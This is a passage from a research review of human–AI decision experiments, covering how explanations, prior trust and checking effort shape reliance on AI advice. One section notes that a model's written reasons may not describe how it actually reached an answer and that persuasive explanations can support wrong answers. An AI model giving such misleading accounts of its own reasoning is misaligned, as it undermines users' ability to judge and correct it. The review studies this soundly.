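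People who reported more trust after the task had relied more on the AI's verdicts (r = .43), used its explanations more often (r = .26) and used the evidence less often (r = −.29). The first figure is uncertain because the preprint also reports a negative correlation between trust and reliance within each of the three groups. Average trust did not differ measurably between the groups, so three negative correlations could not combine into a clearly positive one. At least one set of signs is probably a misprint.

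### What a reader can check

These formats allow different checks, and each leaves something out of view.

| Format | What a reader can check | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Whether the statements fit the question and one another | False facts, and objections that the model left out |
| Links or source text | Whether the source supports the answer | Errors in the source, and other sources that disagree |
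| Probabilities | How strongly the model favours one answer | Whether the model is right as often as its numbers imply |
| Heatmap | Which parts of a picture affected the model's score | What the model made of those parts |
| Reasons for uncertainty | Where the evidence conflicts with the verdict | Whether these conflicts really affected the model's certainty |

A written reason may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4o write a defence of both answers to each of their questions, and the two defences cannot both describe how it would have decided. In the logic experiment, some of ChatGPT-5's answers appeared with reasons that people had written years before the model existed.

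Users often assume that a model's written reasons describe how it reached its answer. In Kim and colleagues' first study, nine of the 16 participants thought ChatGPT's responses were at least partly truthful about this. Some pointed to the step-by-step layout and others to the citations, but neither is good evidence, because a model can add steps or citations to an answer it reached in some other way. Even developers find it very hard to establish whether a written reason describes the process the model used.

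Someone who only wants to check one answer may not need to know how the model reached it. A reader who divides 213 million by 430 million will see that GPT-4o's answer about Brazil is wrong without knowing how the model produced it. The model's actual process matters more when people use its stated reasons to decide how far to trust it on other questions. Suppose a fact-checking model calls a claim true because the claim resembles many true ones, then writes a paragraph that quotes the evidence accurately. A reader who checks the quotations may conclude that the model bases its verdicts on the evidence, and may then accept its verdict on another claim without reading the evidence that contradicts that verdict.

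## Matching explanations to how much a user already trusts the AI

Most experiments on explanations report an average for each group. An average effect near zero could mean that explanations did nothing, or that they helped people who trusted the AI too little and misled people who already trusted it too much. In the second case, a designer might do better by showing explanations only to some people or only at some moments.

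### When the effect depends on trust

Prior trust moderates the effect of explanations if that effect is different for people who start with more trust than for people who start with less. A regression can test this by including explanations, trust and the product of the two:

accuracy = b₀ + b₁E + b₂T + b₃(E × T)

E is 1 for people who see explanations and 0 for people with the black-box version, and T is a person's trust before the task. Explanations change the accuracy of someone with trust T by b₁ + b₃T. If b₃ is zero, they change everyone's accuracy by the same amount, so testing for moderation means testing whether b₃ differs from zero. The same equation can be used with time in place of accuracy.

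In an invented example, trust runs from 0 to 10 and the equation is

accuracy = 60 + 10E + T − 2(E × T)

Half the participants have a trust score of 2 and the other half a score of 8.

| | Black-box version | With explanations | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust of 2 | 62% | 68% | +6 |
| Trust of 8 | 68% | 62% | −6 |
| Everyone | 65% | 65% | 0 |

This could happen if sceptical people reject many right answers until they see explanations, while trusting people accept nearly everything and the explanations remove their last doubts about the wrong answers. A study that reported only the bottom row would appear to show that explanations made no difference. The coefficient of 10 is the effect on somebody with no trust at all, but it is easy to misread as the average effect.

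A significant effect among sceptics and a non-significant one among trusting people would not show that prior trust changes the effect of explanations, because the two effects could be almost the same size. To show that, a study must test the difference between them. If half the participants are sceptical and half trusting, this difference has twice the standard error of the average effect, so detecting it takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size.

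### Explanations at moments of low or high trust

Trust also changes during a task. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tracked it over 30 problems and used each person's latest trust rating to decide what to show them next. Participants answered each problem alone, saw a simulated AI's answer with a confidence percentage, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them.

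Graduates answered school science questions with two options, and doctors chose among four diagnoses for invented patients. The AI was right 71% of the time, and its confidence matched its accuracy. A second version for the science questions was overconfident and right 64% of the time. Each group had 30 graduates or 20 doctors.

A first round without explanations confirmed that people relied on the AI more when they trusted it more. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. These rates, like the study's other results, cover only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

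The correlation between trust and the switch rate was between .80 and .95, far above the .25 in the student drop-out experiment described earlier. Much of the gap probably arises because Srinivasan and Thomason pooled all decisions made at the same trust level and correlated the averages, which removes most of the random variation in individual decisions. At low trust levels, pooling can also mix decisions by people who have just lost trust with decisions by people who never had much.

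The main experiments used two kinds of explanation, both by GPT-4o:

- **Supporting explanations** argued for the AI's answer in three or four sentences. In the adaptive version, they appeared when trust was 4 or lower.
- **Counter-explanations** gave one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. In the adaptive version, they appeared when trust was above 8.

For example, for a child with a sore throat, the supporting explanation for acute laryngitis cited the hoarse voice and recent cold. The counter-explanation was that the pain was around the right tonsil, which might suggest tonsillitis. GPT-4o was instructed to argue for every option, even those it would not have chosen as correct, so wrong answers also got persuasive support.

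The table shows the reported improvements over giving no explanations, at the moments when low or high trust triggered the explanations. Each range covers the three combinations of task and AI.

| | Supporting explanations at low trust | Counter-explanations at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Error they were meant to reduce | Under-reliance: 13–31% lower | Over-reliance: 10–23% lower |
| Under-reliance and over-reliance added together | 9–38% lower | 19–36% lower |
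| Final accuracy | 10–19% higher | 8–20% higher |

Most improvements in the first column and all of those in the second were statistically significant. The middle row matters because an explanation could reduce one kind of error by causing more of the other.

Showing explanations with every answer worked less well than adapting them to the user's trust. Constant supporting explanations lowered the doctors' accuracy. On science questions with the well-calibrated AI, they increased under-reliance when trust was low. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people saw so many persuasive reasons for wrong answers that they stopped believing the explanations. Constant counter-explanations also helped less than adaptive ones. With the overconfident AI, people were worse off with them than with no explanations when their trust was high.

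Another experiment combined the two adaptive versions and used only the well-calibrated AI. In both tasks, people who got supporting explanations when their trust was low and counter-explanations when it was high were more accurate than people who got either kind alone or neither.

The last experiment replaced the simulation with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024. The model answered each science question ten times, giving its reasoning each time. Its most common answer became the advice, and the explanations came from the reasoning behind the ten answers. If all ten answers agreed, there was no counter-explanation to show.

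| | No explanations | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Under-reliance at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Over-reliance at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Accuracy at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The effect on a whole session would be smaller, because explanations could do little when the person already agreed with the AI. The simulated AI's mistakes were random, and people alone got 67% of the science questions right, so the two should have disagreed on about

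0.67 × 0.29 + 0.33 × 0.71 = 43%

of the questions. Even if trust had been very low or very high throughout, a gain of ten points on those questions would raise overall accuracy by only about four points.

### How fair the comparisons are

Srinivasan and Thomason randomly assigned participants to get the adaptive version or no explanations, so a difference between the whole groups would be good evidence that adapting helps. Accuracy over all disagreements improved in almost every case, but they tested significance only for decisions made at low or high trust.

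Those decisions are harder to compare. The adaptive and no-explanation versions are identical until a participant's trust first crosses a threshold, so the first such decision gives a fair comparison. After that, the explanation may change whether the participant answers correctly, which may change how much they trust the AI on the next problem. Later low-trust decisions may therefore come from different kinds of people in the two groups. The same problem affected the comparison between people who watched the news videos and people who did not. It is worse for constant explanations, which could change trust from the first problem.

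The results are also based on few people. When Srinivasan and Thomason averaged the results for each person, most groups had fewer than ten people with at least three low-trust or high-trust decisions. The main analysis did account for repeated decisions by the same person.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the explanations' content, because participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering when a supporting explanation appeared. In a separate test on the science questions, a ten-second pause at high trust, with no explanation, also reduced inappropriate reliance and raised accuracy. A ten-second message that the AI was "thinking" did not help at low trust, but it came before the AI's answer, when participants had nothing new to consider. A group that saw the AI's answer and then waited 15 seconds without an explanation would have separated the effect of the content from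 the effect of the wait.

A product that adapted this way would need to know how much its user trusted it. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of estimating trust from records of earlier answers, but the estimates correlated with people's ratings in new sessions at only .25 to .51. Asking for a rating after each problem barely changed how people relied on the AI, but few users would put up with it outside a study. People outside a study also rarely learn straight away whether an answer was right.

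High trust is sometimes justified. A rating of 9 was probably too high for an AI that was right 71% of the time, but could be reasonable for one that is right 95% of the time. Raising doubts about the better system's answers could do more harm than good. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest comparing trust with the AI's actual reliability instead of using fixed thresholds.

### General trust and loan applications

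A simpler way to adapt explanations would be to use a person's propensity to trust, their general readiness to trust automated systems. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) measured this propensity in an experiment with 306 people. Each participant judged ten loan applications, first alone and then with an AI that was right about seven of them.

One group saw only the AI's answers. The others could also explore explanations through a dashboard or one of three chatbots, the most flexible of which used GPT-4. The explanations showed, for example, which facts most influenced the AI's answer or what change to the application would have reversed it.

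People relied on the AI more when it gave explanations. Relative AI reliance (switching from a wrong first answer to right advice) was 35% without explanations and 48% to 60% with them. Relative self-reliance (keeping a right first answer against wrong advice) was 57% without explanations and 11% to 29% with them, and was lowest with the GPT-4 chatbot. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 67% and did not differ significantly between groups. Average session time rose from 22 minutes without explanations to between 34 and 62 minutes with them.

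Propensity to trust had a similar two-sided relation to reliance, though a much weaker one:

| Measure | Correlation with propensity to trust |
|---|---|
| Trust in this AI | .77 |
| Feeling of understanding the AI | .34 |
| Knowing which facts the AI weighed most | .11 (not significant) |
| Agreement rate | .22 |
| Relative AI reliance | .12 |
| Relative self-reliance | −.19 |
| Final accuracy | .09 (not significant) |

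More trusting people felt they understood the AI better, but they were not measurably better at naming the facts behind its answers. They were slightly more willing to accept both good and bad advice, and the effects on their accuracy seem to have roughly cancelled out. He and colleagues describe the same cancellation for people's trust in this particular AI.

These correlations are too weak to guide decisions about individuals. Propensity accounts for about 1% of the variation in relative AI reliance and 3% in relative self-reliance. The correlation with relative AI reliance (p = .04) would not be significant at the stricter threshold of .0125 that He and colleagues used for their main hypotheses.

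The correlations do not show moderation either. Trusting people may rely on the AI more with or without explanations, and explanations may still affect everyone equally. He and colleagues adjusted for propensity (b₂ in the regression above) in their analyses of understanding and trust, but they report no test of its product with explanations (b₃).

Participants also seem to have answered the propensity questions after the task, along with the rest of the trust questionnaire. Their answers may therefore reflect the session as well as their general attitude, which would make them an imperfect measure of prior trust. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), a study of explanations for an optimisation tool, found that propensity scores rose significantly after people saw explanations. In the group shown explanations in the form of rules, the average rose from 2.7 to 2.9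 out of 5.

### Initial trust and misleading explanations

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, asked 205 people about their trust in AI before the task. Each participant then saw 40 exam-style questions, mostly on academic and professional subjects, each with an AI's answer and an explanation written by Llama 3.3 70B. The answer was right on 10 questions. On the other 30, it was wrong and the explanation supported the wrong answer. Participants rated how much they trusted each explanation from 1 to 7.

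The number of people in each row is an estimate from the number of ratings.

| Initial trust in AI | People | Rating when the AI was wrong | Rating when it was right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly trust | about 5 | 4.61 | 5.78 | 1.17 |
| Somewhat trust | about 79 | 4.80 | 5.12 | 0.32 |
| Neutral | about 65 | 4.33 | 4.67 | 0.34 |
| Somewhat distrust | about 35 | 3.86 | 4.40 | 0.54 |
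| Strongly distrust | about 4 | 3.65 | 3.60 | −0.05 |

Fan and colleagues conclude that people with high initial trust are among the most vulnerable to misleading explanations. The more trusting groups generally rated wrong answers higher, but they also rated right answers higher, so much of the pattern is a general tendency to give higher ratings. The group with the strongest initial trust distinguished best between right and wrong answers, and rated the wrong ones slightly lower than the "somewhat trust" group did. That group had only about five people, so this result could easily reflect a few individuals.

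The larger groups are more informative. People who somewhat distrusted AI rated right answers 0.54 points higher than wrong ones, and people who somewhat trusted it rated them 0.32 points higher. Fan and colleagues tested each group separately but not the difference between them. A rough calculation from the published averages and variances, treating every rating as independent as their tests do, gives p = .08 for that difference. So the evidence is weak that initial trust changed how well people told right answers from wrong ones.

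Question difficulty mattered far more, and Fan and colleagues did use a product term to test it. People rated right answers 1.29 points higher than wrong ones on easy questions, but 0.20 points lower on hard questions. The product coefficient is the difference between these effects, 1.49 points (p < .001). People probably recognized bad explanations when they knew enough to check them, whatever they thought of AI in general.

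Every misleading explanation came with a wrong answer, and no group saw answers without explanations, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a misleading explanation from that of a wrong answer. It also measured participants' trust in the explanations, and participants might have acted differently if they had been giving their own answers.

### Observed trust and assigned trust

Researchers who measure trust beforehand and randomly assign explanations can show that the explanations affect trusting and sceptical people differently, but not that trust causes the difference. Trusting people may know less about the subject, for example, and explanations may mislead them for that reason. Lowering their trust would then not make the explanations safer.

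To show that trust itself matters, researchers have to vary it at random. They could give some participants a practice round in which the AI does well and others one in which it does badly. They would also have to check that trust changed as intended, because it may not. In Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, telling people that the AI was right only half the time made them accept more of its verdicts.

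The three main studies above observed how much participants trusted the AI but did not assign them to different levels of trust. The kitchen-rule experiment came closer by assigning the order in which students saw the AI's strengths and weaknesses. However, students also learned from that order which things the AI recognized badly, so the results provide little evidence about trust itself.

Other experiments have only part of what such a test needs:

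- *Knowing About Knowing* measured propensity to trust before a logical reasoning task and varied whether people saw explanations, so its data could at least show whether the two interact.
- *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) deliberately kept trust out of the way. Its researchers did not give the AI a human character or tell participants how accurate it was, because both can change trust.
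- *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined earlier experience with AI instead of trust. Among people without such experience, written explanations produced as much unwanted trust as warranted trust. Many participants also spent little time on the explanations, which would weaken any effect on them, whatever their prior trust.
- The student drop-out experiment considered how much people thought they knew about the subject, but measured trust only after the last case.

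Few studies have therefore tested this directly. No published experiment seems to measure people's trust beforehand and test whether it changes how explanations affect both time and accuracy, let alone do so with the same people in a video search task and a text task.

Explanations might well affect time and accuracy differently. Someone who distrusts a video tool may watch the whole recording to check its answer, and a marker that leads to the right few seconds could save that person minutes. Someone who accepts the answer without checking has no time to save and might lose some by clicking on the marker. With a short review, sceptical people can check the answer by reading the text, so an explanation would save them little time but could still change which answer they accept. Finding out whether these differences exist would require an experiment with far more people than the single-query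 video study, which had about 40 in each group.

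## Why some experiments find gains and others do not

Explanations may help in some experiments and not in others because of differences in trust or in the effort it takes to check an answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people often accept wrong answers because checking them isn't worth the effort. On this view, an explanation reduces over-reliance when it makes the answer easy to check.

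### The cost of checking an answer

Someone who sees an AI's answer can accept it, ignore it and do the task alone, or use the explanation to check it. Vasconcelos and colleagues expect people to weigh the effort of each option against the value of a right answer, often without noticing that they are doing so. In its simplest form, checking is worthwhile when

(accuracy with checking − accuracy without checking) × value of a right answer > cost of checking

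Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, checking its answers would raise a person's accuracy to 95%, and each right answer earns 50 cents. Checking then earns the person an extra 7.5 cents per answer on average. If they value their time at 20 cents a minute, the usual base pay in these experiments, checking is worthwhile only if it takes less than about 22 seconds. If a right answer earns only 1 cent, the limit drops to about half a second.

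The account predicts that explanations help little when the task is easy, because people can spot a wrong answer without them, or when following the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, the reviews may have been too easy and the arguments about the LSAT questions too hard to follow.

### Mazes of three sizes

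The researchers tested the account with mazes because they could make the task harder by making the maze bigger. Each maze had four possible exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. The explanation was a highlighted line showing the AI's path, which went through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

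The table shows how much over-reliance fell. The values appear to be in log-odds, so a drop of 1.74 would take somebody from accepting half of the AI's wrong answers to about 15% of them.

| Mazes | Comparison | Drop in over-reliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Highlighted path instead of answer only | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium | Highlighted path instead of answer only | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
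| Hard | Highlighted path instead of answer only | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Medium | Highlighted path instead of written directions | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Hard | Highlighted path instead of written directions | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Hard | Reward of 50 cents instead of 1 cent | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The first three rows follow the predicted order, and explanations also raised accuracy on the hard mazes. But the results do not establish that explanations help more on hard mazes than on easy ones. The published tests analyze each maze size separately, and the interval for easy mazes is wide enough to include the effect on hard ones.

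Written directions, such as "left, left, up, right", described the same path but took more effort to follow, and they did not measurably reduce over-reliance compared with the answer alone. However, people were not randomly assigned to written directions or highlights, because the researchers recruited the written-directions group later and compared it with the highlight groups from the first experiment.

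Another version made the AI's errors obvious by turning the line blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. But software that can detect when its line crosses a wall could also reject the answer, so this result is stronger evidence about automatic error checks than about explanations.

The effect of money supports the other half of the account. In the reward experiment, 114 people did some hard mazes for 1 cent per right answer and other hard mazes for 50 cents, and they accepted fewer wrong answers at the higher rate. Low over-reliance in an experiment that paid well for right answers may therefore not carry over to one like Spillner and colleagues', in which participants had nothing to gain by being right.

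The last experiment measured how much people valued an explanation. Its 76 participants repeatedly chose between earning 100 credits for a maze with only the AI's answer and earning fewer credits for one with an explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for an explanation on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for written directions. People therefore gave up more credits for explanations that saved them more effort.

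### How far the account reaches beyond mazes

A highlighted path through a maze is an unusually good explanation because a person can check the answer from the path alone. If the line runs from the start to the exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right. Highlighted words in a film review do not prove that the AI's answer is right.

Before their maze experiments, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the same idea twice with questions about Wikipedia passages, highlighting the AI's answer in the text. They ended both experiments early because the effects did not look large. They suspect that even the hard version, with five paragraphs, was too easy. In the second experiment, at least 17 of the 57 people who had the hard version without highlights wrote that they had skimmed, scanned or searched the text.

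This account is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results. Without a separate measure of effort, they could attribute almost any failure to a task that was too easy or an explanation that was too hard. The account would be easier to test if experimenters first measured how long people took to check an answer with and without the explanation, then predicted where over-reliance would decrease.

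The single-query cooking study also fits only partly, because segment bars made people much faster but did not help them catch more of the AI's errors. One reason may be that the bars made it easy to check for false detections but not for missed activities.

### Circuit boards in a factory

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports large gains in a task where people could check the explanation at a glance. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers each inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which had a defect such as a missing component. All the workers saw an AI's quality score from 0 to 100 and knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. About half, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap that coloured the areas where the board seemed to differ from a defect-free one.

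A worker who approved every board would have been right 86% of the time without finding a single defect. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which gives this worker only 50%:

balanced accuracy = (share of sound boards approved + share of defective boards rejected) ÷ 2

They repeated the experiment with 113 American radiologists, who looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The table shows both sets of results.

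| | Boards, score only | Boards, with heatmap | X-rays, score only | X-rays, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right AI answers accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI answers rejected | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |
| Typical time per image | 5.0 seconds | 4.9 seconds | 10.7 seconds | 10.3 seconds |

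The factory workers did better both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, which happened in few of the experiments described earlier, and they took no longer. But almost all of the gain in accuracy came from cases where the AI was right. The published rates imply that the AI made only about 5 mistakes on the 200 boards, and that the average worker made about 13 without heatmaps and 3 with them. With heatmaps, the average worker avoided about 10 mistakes by accepting more of the AI's right answers and about half a mistake by catching more of its wrong ones.

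With heatmaps, workers slightly outperformed the AI alone, which had a balanced accuracy of 95.6%. This does not establish complementary performance, because no group worked without the AI.

A heatmap on a circuit board is easy to verify because the mark and the evidence are in the same place. The worker compares the coloured area with how a sound board should look, and can easily see a missing component or a speck of dust that the AI has mistaken for a fault. A score of 62 suggests that something is wrong, but the worker must still search the whole board. In Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, by contrast, a heatmap could show which shapes influenced the network's output, but the solver still had to work out the rule.

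Long experience may help with this kind of check, but it was not essential. Heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 points among the factory workers, who had an average of almost 14 years of experience. When Senoner and colleagues gave the boards to online workers without this background, heatmaps still raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 points.

### Radiologists with the same kind of help

The radiologists gained 4.7 points, but their results follow the more familiar pattern. With heatmaps, they accepted more of the AI's right answers and rejected fewer of its wrong ones. Senoner and colleagues do not report a test of the second difference, so it may be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that heatmaps helped radiologists spot errors. Their general conclusion that people with explanations were better at both accepting right answers and overruling wrong ones therefore holds only for the factory.

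Heatmaps did not help the radiologists find more lesions either. Based on the published rates, the radiologists raised about 14 false alarms on the 43 clear X-rays without heatmaps and about 10 with them, and this drop accounts for the whole gain. A heatmap that marked no suspicious area may have reassured them that a clear X-ray was clear.

Whether the radiologists should have followed the AI even more depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The AI alone would have been right on about 45 of the 50 images, compared with about 40 for radiologists who had heatmaps. But the AI found only 71% of the lesions, while the radiologists found 90%. A missed lesion is usually worse than an unnecessary scan, so some of the radiologists' false alarms were probably justified.

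The two experiments' results probably differ partly because the marked area is easier to judge in one than in the other. A person can see whether a component is missing from a board, but a faint shadow on an X-ray may be a lesion, a blood vessel or an overlapping rib, and a coloured patch over it does not show which. This remains an inference, because the experiments also differed in the AI's accuracy and in their participants.

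### Explanations of predictions that nobody can check

In some tasks, people cannot check an answer when they decide. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, asked 1,511 people in two experiments to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would go on a second date. Participants saw facts such as the couple's ages and how attractive, sincere and funny they had found each other. They gave a probability for each couple, then saw the AI's prediction and could revise their own. The AI was right about 79% of the time.

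One third of the participants saw no explanation. Another third saw a bar chart of the facts that most influenced the AI's predictions overall, and the rest saw such a chart for the particular couple. Half of each group also received outcome feedback, learning after each final prediction whether the couple had gone on a second date.

Ahn and colleagues measured what they call behavioural trust by the weight of advice, a measure of reliance. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, with 95% intervals.

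| | First experiment (800 people) | Second experiment (711 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | 0.30 (0.16 to 0.44) | 0.27 (0.10 to 0.44) |
| Chart of the AI's general reasons | 0.15 (0.01 to 0.29) | 0.09 (−0.08 to 0.26) |
| Chart for the particular couple | 0.13 (0.00 to 0.27) | 0.14 (−0.03 to 0.30) |

Only one of the four effects of explanations was statistically significant, and that result changed with how the researchers treated cases in which the person and the AI had started close together. Their conclusion that explanations did not robustly increase trust is fair, but explanations probably did raise reliance slightly, by less than half as much as feedback. All four estimates are positive, and a rough average over the two experiments gives about 0.13 for each chart, with intervals just above zero.

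Neither chart measurably improved people's predictions. Feedback improved them in the first experiment but not clearly in the second. Ahn and colleagues attribute this weak gain to more extreme reactions. With feedback, people moved past the AI's prediction in 21% of cases, compared with 8% without it, and moved away from the prediction in 7%, compared with 3%. They also relied on the AI less when following it had made their previous prediction worse.

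Moving past the AI's prediction was not always a mistake by the researchers' own measure, however. They counted the outcome as 1 or 0 and took the distance between it and the final prediction as the error. If a couple has a 70% chance of a second date, predicting 70% gives an average error of

0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

but predicting 100% gives only 0.30. The data show the same pattern, with the largest improvements among people who had moved about twice as far as the AI's prediction. Participants' bonuses depended on squared error, which rewards a prediction of 70% in this example, so the measure of success did not match what people were paid for.

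The charts may have done so little because they did not make the AI's predictions easier to check. A chart might show that a low rating for shared interests had reduced the AI's prediction, but participants could already see that rating, and nothing on the screen showed whether the couple met again. None of the participants reported difficulty understanding the AI, but they could not use its reasons to find out whether it was right.

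Feedback supplied the missing information, but only about earlier couples. It can show people how reliable the AI is overall, which is one part of calibrated trust, but not whether its next prediction is wrong.

### The average effect across 33 studies

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 33 studies from 27 articles (XAI is short for explainable AI). To qualify, a study had to measure how often people made correct decisions, show explanations during the task, and include a control group with either no AI or an AI without explanations. Haag left out studies that asked people to predict the AI's output. Haag also left out studies in which the same people worked both with and without explanations, because practice in one condition could affect the other.

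The analysis covers three types of explanation. Feature attributions, such as highlighted words and heatmaps, mark the parts of the input that influenced the answer. Example-based explanations show similar cases, and counterfactuals show what change to the input would have led to a different answer. The analysis does not cover reasons written by language models.

Because accuracy varies more in some tasks than in others, Haag expressed each result as a standardized difference:

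effect = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) ÷ standard deviation of people's accuracy

An AI with explanations had an average effect of 0.52 compared with no AI, but only 0.09 (95% interval 0.01 to 0.16) compared with an AI without explanations. If people's accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.09 is less than one percentage point. By the same measure, Senoner and colleagues' test statistics imply effects of about 1.0 for the factory workers and 0.5 for the radiologists, both far above the 0.09 average.

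About 50% of the variation in the effect of explanations seems to reflect real differences between studies rather than chance. When Haag removed the five most extreme of the 68 comparisons, that share fell to 15%, while the average effect barely changed. Most of the experiments are therefore compatible with a similar, very small effect, and a few unusual ones account for much of the disagreement.

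The type of explanation did not account for the mixed results. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and the differences were not significant (p = .49). The types may still differ in how well they work, since the interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21. The categories are also broad. Feature attributions include both a heatmap on a circuit board, which lets people check the answer, and a bar chart about a couple, which does not.

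Haag suggests a related explanation based on cognitive fit theory, which holds that people perform better when the form of the information suits the task. The meta-analysis did not measure this fit or the effort of checking, so it cannot show whether either explains the unusual results.

Studies with a higher risk of bias found larger effects on average. Haag rated each study with a standard checklist for randomized trials, including how researchers assigned people to groups and whether they reported results selectively. The average effect of explanations was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk (p = .02 for the difference). Without the high-risk studies, the overall average fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant (p = .06).

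The true average may therefore be smaller than 0.09. But only four of the 33 studies had a high overall risk of bias, and those four may have differed from the others in other ways, such as their tasks. Haag found no sign that researchers had withheld unfavourable results from publication.

Explanations can change things that matter to users even when their average effect on accuracy is near zero. The meta-analysis did not cover task time, so it would have missed most of the benefit of segment bars in the cooking videos. It also did not separate right AI answers from wrong ones, so it could not detect whether explanations made people accept more of each.

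### Is calibrated trust a false hope?

In their position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), a group of nearly 50 researchers, reject five assumptions of explainable AI. The fifth is that explanations can calibrate users' trust. Their criticism applies to post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces for a model too complex to understand directly, but not to models simple enough for people to follow.

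Much of their evidence concerns how people react to the mere presence of an explanation. They cite a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, who suggested that people take an explanation as a general sign of competence and don't judge its content, and other research in which empty explanations produced about as much trust as genuine ones. In a neuroradiology study, GPT-4's fluent reasons led people to defer to it even when its recommendations were wrong.

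Another of their examples, a study of 457 clinicians, is weaker. A biased AI with explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. That figure combines the harm from the AI's biased answers with any effect of the explanations, so it is not evidence that the explanations added to the harm.

Afroogh and colleagues also give a logical argument against post-hoc explanations, many of which use a second, simpler model to describe the original. If the simpler model matches the original completely, the original was never a black box and needs no explanation. If the match is incomplete, users need a third model to explain how the two differ, then a fourth, and so on. The second half of this argument assumes that an explanation must be complete to be useful, but a factory worker can use a heatmap to find a missing component without knowing how the AI calculated its score.

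Good evidence supports the criticism as a warning against expecting explanations to calibrate trust by default. Haag's average is close to zero, the radiologists rejected no more of the AI's errors with heatmaps than without, and the charts in the dating experiments did not improve predictions. But the stronger claim that post-hoc explanations cannot calibrate trust conflicts with the factory experiment, where workers who saw post-hoc heatmaps explaining an opaque score accepted more right answers (p = .011) and rejected more wrong ones (p = .007). This is evidence of better reliance rather than better-calibrated trust, but reliance determines whether a defective board leaves the factory.

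The maze experiments are a less direct counterexample. Vasconcelos and colleagues simulated both the AI and its paths, so there was no complex model to explain. The experiments show that people will use an explanation to catch errors when it makes the errors easy to see, but not that current methods can produce such explanations for real systems.

Afroogh and colleagues want to replace explanation with verification, in which qualified experts test a system and certify how well it performs. Certification could help people judge an AI's overall reliability, as feedback did in the dating experiments, but it would not identify individual mistakes. If the factory's AI were certified as right on 195 of 200 boards, someone would still have to find the five it got wrong, which the heatmaps helped people do.

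The contrast between explanation and verification is also less sharp than the paper suggests, because the explanations that worked best were the ones people could use to verify an answer. This fits one of the paper's own examples, in which a heatmap highlights a lesion that a radiologist has already found on a mammogram but does not help the radiologist decide whether to order a biopsy.

For individual cases, Afroogh and colleagues recommend safeguards that make users think before accepting an answer, such as the question "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?" But according to Vasconcelos and colleagues, safeguards of this kind that Buçinca and colleagues tested in 2021 led users to accept fewer of the AI's right answers as well as fewer of its wrong ones.
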